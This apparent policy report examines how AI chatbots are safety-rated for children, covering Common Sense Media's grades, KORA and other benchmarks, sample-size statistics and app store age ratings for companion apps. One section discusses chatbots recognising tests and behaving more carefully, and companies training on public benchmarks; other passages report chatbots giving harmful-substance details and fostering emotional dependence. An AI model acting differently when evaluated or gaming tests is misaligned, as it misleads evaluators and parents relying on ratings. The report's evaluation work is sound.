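The overall level depends on how bad each harm would be and how likely it is. A harm with negligible consequences is rated Low at worst, even if testers expect it to happen. A severe harm is rated High if it's unlikely and Unacceptable if it would happen even infrequently, so the worst harms can decide the overall level on their own. ChatGPT for Teens got an Unacceptable overall, with an Unacceptable on two principles, a High on four and a Moderate on two.

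The researchers also test for a few harms they call Red Lines, including encouraging self-harm and reinforcing delusions. A chatbot must currently recognise at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis.

These rules leave a lot to judgement, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. Its grid has no percentages to separate "unlikely" from "infrequent". In March 2026 the organisation rated Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, Moderate. Yet its testers had mentioned suicidal thoughts in one chat, opened a new one and received details about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. If the researchers had classed that as a severe harm, the grid would have required a rating of at least High.

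### Why Claude was both "minimal" and "unacceptable"

| Date | Product or use | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude | Minimal |
| August 2024 | Gemini | Low |
| August 2024 | Perplexity | High |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT | High |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, for mental-health support | Unacceptable |
| March 2026 | Claude | Moderate |
| July 2026 | AI features in Google Search | Unacceptable |
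| October 2026 | ChatGPT, including ChatGPT for Teens | Unacceptable |

The two grades behind Claude's apparent fall from best to worst in 15 months measured different things. Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (2024) concentrated on stereotypes, misinformation and whether users could tell when a chatbot might be wrong. Claude did well partly because Anthropic was clear about its principles and limits, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024).

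Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered a single use. The organisation's researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford posed as teenagers with 13 conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. They sent each of four chatbots isolated messages and also held long conversations in which the symptoms emerged gradually. All four missed warning signs. Claude had no special protections for teenagers, because Anthropic restricts it to adults.

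Both grades could have been fair, since a chatbot can be candid about its limits and still fail to recognise psychosis. But Claude's general grade remained Minimal until March 2026, so for four months a parent could have found either grade, depending on which page she opened.

ChatGPT's grades are confusing for a similar reason. In 2025 it was rated High risk in general and Unacceptable for mental-health support. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* combined the two tests and based the grade on the worse result.

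Common Sense Media's method had changed too. An earlier version of its methods page had the same grid and eight principles but no Red Lines. Grades from 2024 and 2026 should therefore be dated when they appear together, even though a tougher test is often a better one.

### Who pays for the tests?

In May 2026 Common Sense Media moved this work into its Youth AI Safety Institute, which started with a $20 million annual budget, as Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*. Besides its crash-test-style ratings, the institute plans to write tests that companies can run on their own models.

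The institute's funders include the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy individuals, but also Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The institute says that, to protect its independence, it alone controls its standards, research and published results. Its advisers can't be current employees or affiliates of funders or partner organisations, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

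The arrangement is better than TRUSTe's because the institute chooses what to test, and a company can't buy a grade or stop one from appearing. But the institute depends on money from companies whose products it grades, and it may want their funding again next year. An AI company mainly stands to gain from a favorable grade, unlike the insurers who fund car crash tests.

So far there is little sign of favouritism towards funders. The institute launched with the OpenAI Foundation's support, and five months later it gave ChatGPT its worst grade and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teenage version. Anthropic is also a funder, and Claude has the best recent grade in the table, but a separate testing project, KORA, also ranked Anthropic's models highest. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, which covers models from nine companies, reports a median score of 75% for Anthropic's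 models and 55% for OpenAI's.

### The argument over ChatGPT for Teens

The October 2026 assessment is the most detailed the institute has published on a general chatbot, and OpenAI disputes much of it. The researchers tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again on similar accounts after OpenAI announced the teenage version on August 18. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in all.

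Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis line, a professional or some other medical help. ChatGPT suggested at least one of these in 77% of its replies before the launch and 74% after it. Both figures are well below 95%, but with 201 prompts, chance could easily explain the small fall. The share naming a crisis line fell further, from 33% to 23% overall and from 63% to 3% for depression. The share telling the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and reviewers thought much of the advice was clinically sound.

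The researchers couldn't tell how much of the change came from the teenage settings, because OpenAI might also have altered the underlying model between July and September. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios its own, larger-scale data showed crisis lines appearing more often to under-18s in this period. OpenAI's data and the institute's results could both be right. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT named crisis lines less often for depression but far more often for substance use, so the overall trend depends on what teenagers talk about.

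OpenAI has a stronger objection to the test of parental alerts. Testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. OpenAI then explained that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. Only the accounts linked for longer can show whether alerts work, and the institute didn't say how many of those there were.

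The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, because it received them only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Those accounts had presumably also been linked for longer, so the test couldn't fully separate the effect of history from the effect of time since linking. Still, a parent who links an account at bedtime is unlikely to expect that alerts won't start until the early hours, and OpenAI's help page didn't mention the delay until after the tests.

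Timing also matters for age prediction, the system meant to move under-18s who registered as adults into the teenage version. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The test shows that a 13-year-old could go a week without the full teenage protections, but it can't show that age prediction never works, because OpenAI says the system can take up to two weeks.

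### Who decides what a good reply is?

Some of the disagreement is about what the product should do. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide a child through homework instead of doing it. Testers found that a teenager could get around this by deleting one word from the start of a message. Common Sense Media counted this as a failure, but OpenAI says it made the feature flexible on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts. More testing can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree on how the feature behaves.

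Dixon, an analyst at the institute, notes in *What we’ve learned from three years of testing AI* that every AI company sets its own safety standard and that none is broadly accepted. The institute wants to supply one that is. Robbie Torney, who leads its evaluations, admits in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a set of marking rules can look thorough and still be one team's opinion. The paper also lists most of the problems discussed below.

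A chatbot that just met the example threshold of 95% would miss 500 of every 10,000 clear statements that a child was in crisis. Anyone setting a higher threshold would also need to consider false alarms. ChatGPT offered crisis or medical resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, although the experts thought none of the prompts called for them. A chatbot could pass a crisis-detection test by adding a helpline to every reply, but teenagers would soon learn to ignore it.

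### Adults and AI models playing teenagers

Common Sense Media's testers are adults pretending to be teenagers. They play characters with a family history, a diagnosis and a plan for what to reveal and when. Clinicians help make the characters realistic, but a real 14-year-old may never mention the problem, or may mention it once in the middle of a question about chemistry. Torney concedes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

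Automated tests often use another AI model to play the child. This is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but the model may be more articulate than a child or disclose feelings more readily. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* says that experts validated its scenarios, but that its simulated children may still not talk like real ones.

Records of real conversations would help most. Herlin asks companies to share anonymized records so that researchers can see what children ask and when signs of distress appear. But children may still be identifiable from what they confide, even with their names removed. Researchers would probably have to study the records under the company's supervision or in some other secure way.

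### What the automated tests have found

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or scenarios that researchers can put to many models. Several groups have published benchmarks for child safety since early 2025. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, built on how pupils had used and misused a chatbot in a middle school, and tested whether six models would refuse unsuitable requests. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) separated younger children from teenagers, and *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 models across three stages of childhood.

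*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) criticised most existing tests for stopping after one question, and used simulated children of different ages instead. *CAREBench* (2026) added adults who want a chatbot's help to harm a child. A rating based on children's own conversations would miss this danger.

| Benchmark | Ages | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | Under 18 | Models differed widely in how safely they treated children |
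| Jiao and colleagues | 7–12 and 13–17 | Leading models had serious safety failures |
| Xing and colleagues | 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18 | More interactive models tended to be less suitable for the child's age |
| *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* | 7–11 | Replies improved when the model knew the child's age |
| *CAREBench* | Under 18 | Every model had important gaps |
| Herlin | Children and teenagers | The average model failed nearly half the scenarios |

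The benchmarks show that models fail too often with children, but their scores can't be compared directly. Khoo and colleagues tested for refusals, while *CAREBench* also accepts replies that calm the situation or redirect the user. A model that gently steers a sad child towards a teacher could therefore do well on *CAREBench* but badly on Khoo and colleagues' test.

### Testing the model or the app

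Most benchmarks, like *SAFE-Teen*, test a model without the app's filters, memory, parental controls or age prediction. Torney warns that such a test can score "a version of the product no teen has ever used".

When KORA told models the child's age, all 32 improved, by an average of 26 points. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* found that hints that the user was a child raised scores by 9% to 47%, and that stating the age raised them by a further 10% to 30%. A benchmark that leaves out the age may therefore underrate an app that passes it to the model, while one that includes it may overrate an app whose young users have registered as adults. Even an app that has the user's age may make little use of it. Common Sense Media's testers found no meaningful difference between ChatGPT's treatment of 13- and 17-year-olds.

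KORA has since tested 11 apps that children use. An AI model posed as a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 and chatted through each app's ordinary screen, and another AI model marked the conversations. Researchers also ran 22 checks on features such as sign-up, privacy settings and ways to report abuse. Each app received a combined grade from A to E. None got an A and only one got a B. The apps' settings generally looked safer than their conversations, 47% of which failed, so inspecting features alone would have missed much of the problem.

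Some businesses already use scores for bare models as labels. According to KORA, Skolon, a digital platform for schools, is adding KORA's scores beside the models its users can choose. The scores help users compare models, but a teacher could easily mistake a model's score for a rating of the whole service.

### Who marks the replies?

In most automated tests, an AI model marks each reply as safe or unsafe. It can mark thousands of conversations overnight by the same rules, but it may share the weaknesses of the model it is testing. If each model fails to detect that a girl who keeps going to the bathroom after meals may have an eating disorder, the chatbot's replies to her will be marked safe.

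Human experts can also disagree. One psychiatrist might want a crisis line in every reply about self-harm, while another might worry that including it would end the conversation. Researchers normally check for this by having several experts mark the same replies separately and calculating how often they agree. At least three experts reviewed each mental-health prompt in the ChatGPT for Teens assessment, but the institute did not calculate their agreement. That figure would be useful for a verdict this serious.

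The final grade then has to be useful to parents. KORA deliberately uses risky scenarios, so its 47% failure rate doesn't apply to children's ordinary chats. Common Sense Media's "Unacceptable" rating for ChatGPT is clearer advice, since it means under-18s shouldn't use it. But Grok and Meta AI have the same rating, so it doesn't help a parent choose between the three if their child will use one anyway.

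### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a rater holds 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and none goes badly. If the chatbot fails in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, the chance of this result is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So the rater can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 1,000, but can't rule out lower rates, and the chatbot could still fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations.

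The same calculation works for any number of conversations, *n*. The rater finds the failure rate *p* at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 – *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *n* is large, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly –3.

| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
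|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 530,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 104 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

KORA held four conversations with each app on each of 26 risks, making 104 per app. An app that handled all four conversations about one risk perfectly might still fail half the time on that risk. But for an app that fails about half of all its conversations, the 104 together give its overall failure rate to within roughly ten percentage points. That is enough to tell a very good app from a very bad one, though chance could reverse the order of two apps with neighbouring grades.

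Sixty correct answers out of sixty are enough to show that a chatbot recognises at least 95% of crises. Showing that something happens less than once in a million conversations takes about three million conversations in which it never happens. At ten minutes each, these would take one full-time tester about 250 years. Only automated testers could run that many, and their results would depend on how well they imitate children.

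A rater can save a great deal of work by concentrating on dangerous subjects. If 1% of children's conversations are about self-harm, testers who find no failures in 3,000 conversations on that subject can conclude that at most about one in 1,000 of such conversations goes badly. Those failures would make up at most about one in 100,000 of all children's conversations. Testers who chose conversations at random would need about 300,000 to get 3,000 about self-harm.

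The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what children say. Sending one question 3,000 times reveals very little about how the chatbot would answer a different question. A hundred messages in one conversation are closer to one test than to a hundred, because each reply depends on what came before. "More than 4,000 prompts" is therefore weaker evidence than 4,000 separate conversations would be.

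### Long conversations and new ones

The 2025 review of mental-health support found that chatbots often gave suitable, apparently scripted answers to a single clear message. They did much worse in longer conversations, where they became distracted by details or offered medical explanations for psychiatric symptoms. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, the quality of replies to simulated children dropped by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale over a conversation.

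But a long conversation can also make a chatbot safer. Common Sense Media's *Claude* (2026) reports that Claude used earlier signs of distress to interpret later questions that seemed harmless on their own. The protection often disappeared when the tester opened a new chat, even with the memory feature switched on. A thorough test therefore needs both long chats and several separate chats on the same account.

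ChatGPT's reminders to take a break show how easily a test could miss a flaw in a safeguard. In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw only two reminders, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions split between different chats. The reminders seemed to depend on the length of the chat, not on how long the teenager had spent talking. An examiner who tried only one very long chat might have concluded that they worked.

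Even three hours is short compared with months of daily use. A child's attachment to a chatbot may build up slowly, and KORA says its own short conversations can't capture that. Researchers could keep test accounts running for months, but by then the company would probably have changed the product.

### Retesting after an update

A full assessment by the institute can take weeks, because people hold the conversations and review the replies. Torney points out that the product may have changed by the time the results appear. Testing of Claude ended on February 25, 2026, and the review came out a month later. ChatGPT changed during its test. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but didn't start them until September 10, more than two weeks after the second round of testing began.

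New versions aren't always safer. In KORA's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but two later models scored lower than GPT-5.2. Grok's scores fell by about 11 points over three releases. Google's Gemini 3 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although *ForesightSafety Bench* had found a Gemini 3 model much better at resisting deliberate attacks. A company therefore can't assume that a new model deserves the old one's rating, even if the new model has improved on another measure of safety.

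Automated tests could provide an early warning. The institute is turning parts of its human testing into automated checks with the technical groups Transluce and Humane Intelligence, according to Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark*. It has also started a project with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to learn which test methods are reliable. A rater could run a few thousand automated conversations after every update and call in the experts if the results got worse. The label would need to show the version tested and the date of the last full test, and would have to expire if nobody repeated the test.

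The rater would also need to know when a company had updated its chatbot. Companies often adjust filters and instructions without changing the product's name. Regular tests on ordinary accounts might detect the larger changes, but a rating scheme would work much better if companies had to report their updates.

### What if the chatbot knows it's a test?

A chatbot can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave more carefully than usual. An unnaturally complete life story or a string of unrelated crises in one afternoon could reveal the test. The rating would then describe how the chatbot behaves in tests rather than with ordinary users. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because even 3,000 good conversations would all share this flaw.

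Testers can make a chatbot less likely to recognise a test by using ordinary accounts, mixing homework and gossip with the serious questions, and copying the way children write. They can also compare their results with records of real conversations, if the company allows it. A chatbot that does much better in tests than in similar real conversations may be recognising the tests, though the test questions may also have been too easy.

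A company can also train its model on tests it has seen, and several of the child-safety benchmarks are public. Keeping the questions secret makes that harder, but then companies can't review them. *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens* reports that Google complained about this after Gemini was rated. A rater could publish some examples and the marking rules, keep the rest secret, and let an independent expert examine the full set when a company disputes its grade.

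## How accurate are the age ratings chatbots already carry?

Every chatbot in Apple's or Google's app store already has an age rating. The rating is based on the developer's answers to a questionnaire, and nobody has to test the chatbot by talking to it. Many companion chatbots have ratings that are hard to believe, and Apple has just tightened its rules for them. The ratings of general assistants are more plausible, but they depend heavily on how each company interprets the questions.

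### How Apple turns answers into an age

Apple asks developers about roughly 25 features and kinds of content. For a feature such as advertising, the answer is yes or no. For content such as swearing, the developer chooses between none, infrequent and frequent. Each answer has a minimum age, and the highest of these becomes the app's rating: 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+. These are the rows of Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* that matter most for chatbots:

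| Content | If infrequent | If frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing or crude humour | 9+ | 13+ |
| Mature or suggestive themes | 9+ | 16+ |
| Medical or treatment information | 13+ | 16+ |
| Alcohol, tobacco or drugs | 13+ | 18+ |
| Realistic violence | 13+ | 18+ |
| Sexual content or nudity, not explicit | 13+ | 18+ |

Apple doesn't allow explicit sexual content in the App Store at any age rating. A developer who thinks the calculated rating is too low can raise it, but nobody can lower it, according to AppleInsider's *App Store developers must now provide more age rating details*.

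For example, the App Store listing for ChatGPT, a general assistant, declared seven kinds of content in June 2026, all infrequent. Four of them (realistic violence, drugs, sexual content and medical information) require a rating of at least 13+, and none requires a higher one, so ChatGPT is rated 13+.

OpenAI's answer that medical information is infrequent in ChatGPT may be wrong, since many children have asked AI about their health or body. Some of those questions would count as wellness, which only requires 9+, but answering "frequent" for medical information would have made the rating 16+. Apple's definitions don't include a numerical threshold for "frequent". In 2025 Apple told developers to include "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when judging frequency, 9to5Mac reports, so a chatbot's replies do count. But their frequency is hard to judge because one user may never see a swear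 word while another repeatedly asks for crude jokes.

According to the listing, some of ChatGPT's content may deserve a higher rating, and OpenAI manages access to it with controls inside the app. The 13+ rating therefore depends on OpenAI knowing which users are 13.

The same declarations can produce different age ratings in different countries. Under Apple's regional tables, ChatGPT's would produce 12+ in South Korea, 14 in Brazil and 16+ in Vietnam. The differences are larger for games. An app that declares only loot boxes is rated for all ages in South Korea, for 9 and over in most countries, and only for adults in Brazil. An age rating can follow the rules and still reflect a government's or company's opinion about what children should see.

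### Apple's new rule on romantic companions

Suppose an app offers a chatbot boyfriend who remembers the user, flirts with her and says he loves her, but is never explicit. Under the table above, the app could get almost any rating, depending on what its developer declares. Apple counts "mild romantic intimacy" as sexual content, so a strict developer would declare it frequent and get 18+. One who considered it infrequent would get 13+. Another might see only occasional suggestive themes and get 9+, and one who thought the app innocent could declare nothing and get 4+.

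Apple has now added a question that should settle such cases. Since November 16, 2026, developers have had to declare whether their app includes dating or "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". If it does, the app is rated 18+, however mild the romance. According to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026), the rule applies even if romance is only a small part of the app.

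Developers must answer the new questions when they next update an app, and no later than January 12, 2027, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Until then, some companion apps will still show ratings based on the old questions.

A yes-or-no question is much easier to answer than one about frequency, but some cases remain unclear. Apple's definition covers a "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion". A general assistant might play a user's boyfriend for an evening if asked, and its developer could reasonably argue that this doesn't make it a companion.

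The new question also doesn't cover companions that act only as friends. When KORA tested AI apps by posing as a lonely 10-year-old, one replied, "I'd choose you every day. No judging, no leaving, ever." Many parents would find that disturbing, but it isn't sexual or clearly romantic. Apple's questionnaire has no entry for emotional dependence or encouraging self-harm. A developer could answer every question truthfully and still get a 4+ for an app that urges a child to confide in nobody else.

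### One questionnaire, many ratings

Google Play uses the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) questionnaire, which is also used for downloaded games. One set of answers produces an ESRB rating in the Americas, a PEGI rating in most of Europe, a USK rating in Germany and so on. According to Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games and the ads served on both*, the boards can change a rating after reviewing an app, developers can appeal, and Google may remove an app over false answers.

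Developers see the calculated ratings before they submit them, and can start a new questionnaire if they think the ratings don't reflect the app. This is a sensible way to correct honest mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest developer find out which answer is keeping the app from a Teen rating. Google tells users that the ratings are the responsibility of developers and IARC.

*Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023) compared how five boards rated 9,453 apps and found inconsistencies for 19% of them. One app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds in Germany but Mature 17+ in the United States. Since the boards normally start from the same answers from developers, dishonesty probably isn't the main cause. The study suggests that the boards have different rules for sensitive content, and recommends letting parents see the ratings from other countries.

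### Girlfriends for four-year-olds

The largest study of companion chatbots' age ratings comes from Deepsee.io, a firm that screens places where ads might appear. In July 2026 it collected the store listings of 4,346 companion apps. Deepsee.io warns advertisers that such apps are high risk, so it benefits commercially if the stores' own ratings look unreliable. But the listings are public, so a rival could check its count.

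According to PPC Land, 60% of the listings had ratings that opened them to minors, meaning Teen or lower on Google Play and 12+ or lower at Apple. The two stores differed considerably:

| | Google Play | App Store |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps listed | 1,464 | 2,882 |
| Rated as open to minors | 1,120 (77%) | 1,469 (51%) |
| Changed rating | 56 | 252 |

More than a third of the App Store listings, 1,058 in all, had a 4+ rating. They included *ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend* and *AI Boyfriend Chat - Husby*. On Google Play, *Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI* was rated Everyone. It was listed with a million downloads but no user ratings, so the download count may also be unreliable.

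The study's Apple figures use the older scale of 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+, which Apple still shows on devices with older software. Some apps that were 17+ on that scale, such as those with unrestricted web access, are 16+ on the new one. The share of apps open to a 16-year-old is therefore probably above 60%.

Deepsee.io judged the apps by their names and descriptions, so its 60% figure is not an error rate. Some companions may suit teenagers, and an app with "girlfriend" in its name may turn out to be tame. But it's hard to think of a chatbot girlfriend that would be suitable for a four-year-old.

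The percentage also counts an obscure app the same as a popular one. On Apple's App Store, apps rated 17+ made up about half of the listings but had 81% of all user ratings, so most of the suspiciously low age ratings belonged to apps that few people use. Google Play is less reassuring, because two of the biggest companion apps, Character.AI and Talkie, were rated Teen and had 50 million downloads each.

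The low ratings are more worrying given how children use these apps. The study cites research by Aura, a family-safety company, which found that sexual or romantic role-play was the largest category of children's interaction with companions, at 36%, compared with 13% for homework help.

### Why the two stores disagree

Deepsee.io found 306 apps in both stores. Of these, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ in Apple's store, while only four were the other way round. If developers were simply careless, the mistakes should have been more evenly split. Either Google's questionnaire tends to produce lower ages or developers answer it less strictly.

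The questionnaires explain at least part of the gap. *QwenSafe* (2026) points out that Netflix had a 12+ in both stores for different reasons. Those on Apple's listing included realistic violence, swearing and sexual content, while the Android listing mentioned only in-app purchases. Google's published rating descriptions cover suggestive themes and sexual content, but have nothing like Apple's new clause on virtual companions. A developer could therefore answer both questionnaires honestly and get two different age ratings.

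The table shows the ratings of some well-known chatbots between May and November 2026. The 17+ ratings are on Apple's older scale.

| Chatbot | App Store | Google Play in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18+ | Teen |
| Character.AI | 17+ | Teen |
| Replika | 17+ | Teen |
| PolyBuzz | 17+ | Mature 17+ |
| Talkie | 18+, until Apple removed it | Teen |

Claude is the oddest case because it is rated Teen on Google Play, although Anthropic restricts it to adults. The Google Play listing, *Claude by Anthropic*, also carries the note "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised". Tech Dev Notes' *Claude by Anthropic*, a copy of the Apple listing, shows 18+, which matches Anthropic's policy. In some US states, Anthropic also uses age information from the app stores to keep minors out.

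Claude's 18+ rating doesn't seem to come from its content either. MixRank's *Claude by Anthropic* lists what Anthropic declared to Apple, with all sensitive content marked as infrequent. Those answers would produce a 13+ rating, so Anthropic presumably raised it. OpenAI declared much the same content for ChatGPT and left its rating at 13+. The five-year difference reflects which customers each company wants.

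The age ratings in Apple's store could easily mislead a parent. Common Sense Media's latest grade for Claude is better than its latest for ChatGPT, but Apple's store gives Claude the higher age rating. A phone set to allow apps for 13-year-olds would block Claude and allow ChatGPT.

Character.AI's Teen rating hasn't changed, but it has become more accurate because the company no longer lets under-18s chat freely with its characters. In May 2026, though, the app's Google Play listing, *Character AI*, still advertised "unlimited AI conversations", and the description didn't tell parents that teenagers couldn't have them. When Deepsee.io's researchers registered as a minor, the app restricted them as promised. They then got the full version within minutes by opening a new account on the same phone with an adult's birth date.

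Reports conflict on the age rating of the chatbot Talkie. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) lists it as 18+ in both Apple's and Google's stores. Two days later, Kowalski's *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store* (2026) reported that the app was still rated Teen on Google Play in the United States. Both could be right, because Google shows each country the rating from its own board, and the journalists who investigated Talkie worked partly in Britain and Australia.

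Parents told journalists that characters on the chatbot app Talkie had held sexual and abusive conversations with their children. Apple removed the app worldwide after the journalists asked it for comment. According to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026), Talkie had 11 million monthly users, reportedly including thousands of children. The app already had the highest possible age rating in Apple's store, so a stricter rating couldn't have helped there.

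### Do ratings improve with time?

Wrong ratings would matter less if developers or stores gradually corrected them. In Deepsee.io's data, most of the 56 rating changes on Google Play raised the age. PolyBuzz moved from Teen to Mature 17+, but it had already become popular while rated Teen. Replika's rating was lowered from Mature 17+ to Teen.

Apple's age ratings showed no clear trend. Developers lowered the ratings of 132 apps, 57 of them straight from 17+ to 4+, and raised those of 120. Character.AI's rating rose from 12+, the age shown in an older copy of its Apple listing, SplitMetrics' *Character AI*.

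The study compared listings and didn't check whether the products had changed. Some developers may have removed sexual content or added a filter. PPC Land argues that a rating isn't really a classification if it can fall so far while the product stays the same. That would be a fair criticism if these products had stayed the same.

*Detecting and Characterising Mobile App Metamorphosis in Google Play Store* (2024), a broader study, gives a more optimistic explanation for such changes. It followed 4,518 apps over five years, and 504 of them (11%) changed rating. The researchers attribute this mostly to developers correcting earlier mistakes and following Google's guidelines more closely. But the study covered all kinds of apps, and the maker of a girlfriend app has more reason to give a false rating than the maker of a puzzle game, because a 17+ rating keeps the app off every phone on which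 a parent has blocked adult apps.

### What other audits have found

Some ratings remain doubtful even after extra review. Google gives some children's apps a "teacher approved" badge after consulting experts. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) used an AI model to predict the right rating for 2,172 of these apps from their listings. The prediction differed from the official rating for 10.4% of them. Nine months later, about a third of the apps with mismatched ratings were no longer in the store.

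The disagreements were mostly minor, with 92% about whether an app rated G, for everyone, should have been PG, which only recommends parental guidance. The AI model may also have been wrong, and developers withdraw apps for many ordinary reasons.

Apps with questionable age ratings are easy to find. Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* describes a review by the campaign groups Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action. In 24 hours, the groups and a researcher found more than 200 apps in Apple's store that had worrying content but were rated 4+, 9+ or 12+, including AI girlfriends. They searched only the categories they considered risky, so the result doesn't show how common such apps are.

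Parental controls can make a wrong rating worse. In October 2026 another campaign group, the Tech Transparency Project, published *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, an investigation of apps that undress people in photographs. Apple's and Google's app stores both ban these apps. The researchers opened four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and gained access to 135 of the apps.

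For *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), Bot Mutiny set the parental controls on two of its test accounts to allow only apps suitable for 13-year-olds. It still downloaded 24 nudify apps on the Apple account and 51 on the Google one, because the apps were rated for that age. These weren't chatbots, but the same controls rely on the same kind of rating for chatbots. A parent who had set up the controls would have had good reason to think their child was safe.

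### Would testing produce better ratings?

Self-declaration works badly when a developer gains from a low age rating and nobody checks the app. Checking developers' answers would deal with the girlfriend apps rated 4+. It would do much less for ChatGPT, whose 13+ rating follows from fairly ordinary answers about swearing, violence and drugs. Apple would have to change its questions to learn how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager, because it doesn't ask about that now.

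These audits don't show that ratings based on tests would be more accurate than declared ones. None compared an app's declared rating with the results of a large set of conversations, and tests can also be wrong, as the disputes over ChatGPT for Teens showed. A fair comparison would pick companion apps at random and test them on accounts set to a child's age. It would then measure how often the declared and tested ratings disagreed, and which better predicted the problems real children had.

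Catching a false declaration is much easier than measuring safety, which can take thousands of conversations. If a developer tells Apple that an app contains no romantic companion, and the chatbot then flirts with a tester for ten minutes, the tester has shown that the declaration is false.

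## Who would issue a rating, and what could enforce it?

A tester who gets a chatbot rated 4+ to flirt has shown that the app's content declaration is false, but the app keeps its rating unless somebody has the power to change it. Even a correct rating won't keep children out unless somebody checks users' ages. Different organisations can do these jobs. With American video games, an industry board assigns the rating and shops decide whether to enforce it.

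### Four possible issuers

In the United States, industry boards usually issue ratings, partly to avoid government regulation. In April 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas ordinance under which a city board classified films, but on the same day it let New York punish a shopkeeper for selling sexual magazines to a 16-year-old. Film studios could see that better-written laws might follow, and by November they had their own ratings. Games companies set up the ESRB in 1994 after senators threatened to regulate them.

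A board run by chatbot makers could probably get information that outsiders can't, such as records of conversations and notice of updates. It would also need companies that could block unrated chatbots. The ESRB, which rates video games, relies on Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft, which don't allow unrated games on their consoles. The nearest equivalents for chatbots are Apple and Google, which run app stores, but Google's own chatbot, Gemini, competes with the ones Google would be blocking. Both companies also build assistants into their phones, which children can use without downloading them from a store.

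A state office can act without the industry's consent. Brazil's Ministry of Justice oversees age ratings, and in June 2025 it raised Instagram's from 14 to 16. Officials decided 14 was too low after seeing only some of Instagram's posts, just as they could read only some of a chatbot's replies. But in 2016 Brazil's Supreme Court limited enforcement, ruling that the state couldn't punish broadcasters for showing a programme earlier in the day than its rating advised.

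In South Korea, nobody may distribute a game without a rating. Approved companies, including Apple and Google, rate most games themselves, while a state committee rates games for adults and can overrule the companies. In 2022 the committee decided that *Blue Archive*, a game about armed schoolgirls, should be for adults only. Its publisher, Nexon, made a separate version for teenagers, much as OpenAI later did with ChatGPT. Thousands of angry players petitioned for an audit of the committee, and the auditors found that it had paid in full for a computer system its contractor never finished. A state office that rated chatbots could also be badly run, and a government could use it to punish a company whose chatbot gives political answers it dislikes.

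A non-profit such as Common Sense Media can open an account, test a chatbot and publish a grade the chatbot's maker dislikes, all without anyone's permission. But it can't demand the company's records, and stores can choose whether to act on the grade. Apple already shows Common Sense Media's age advice beside films in its TV app. Common Sense Media's independence depends on its donors, who include AI companies.

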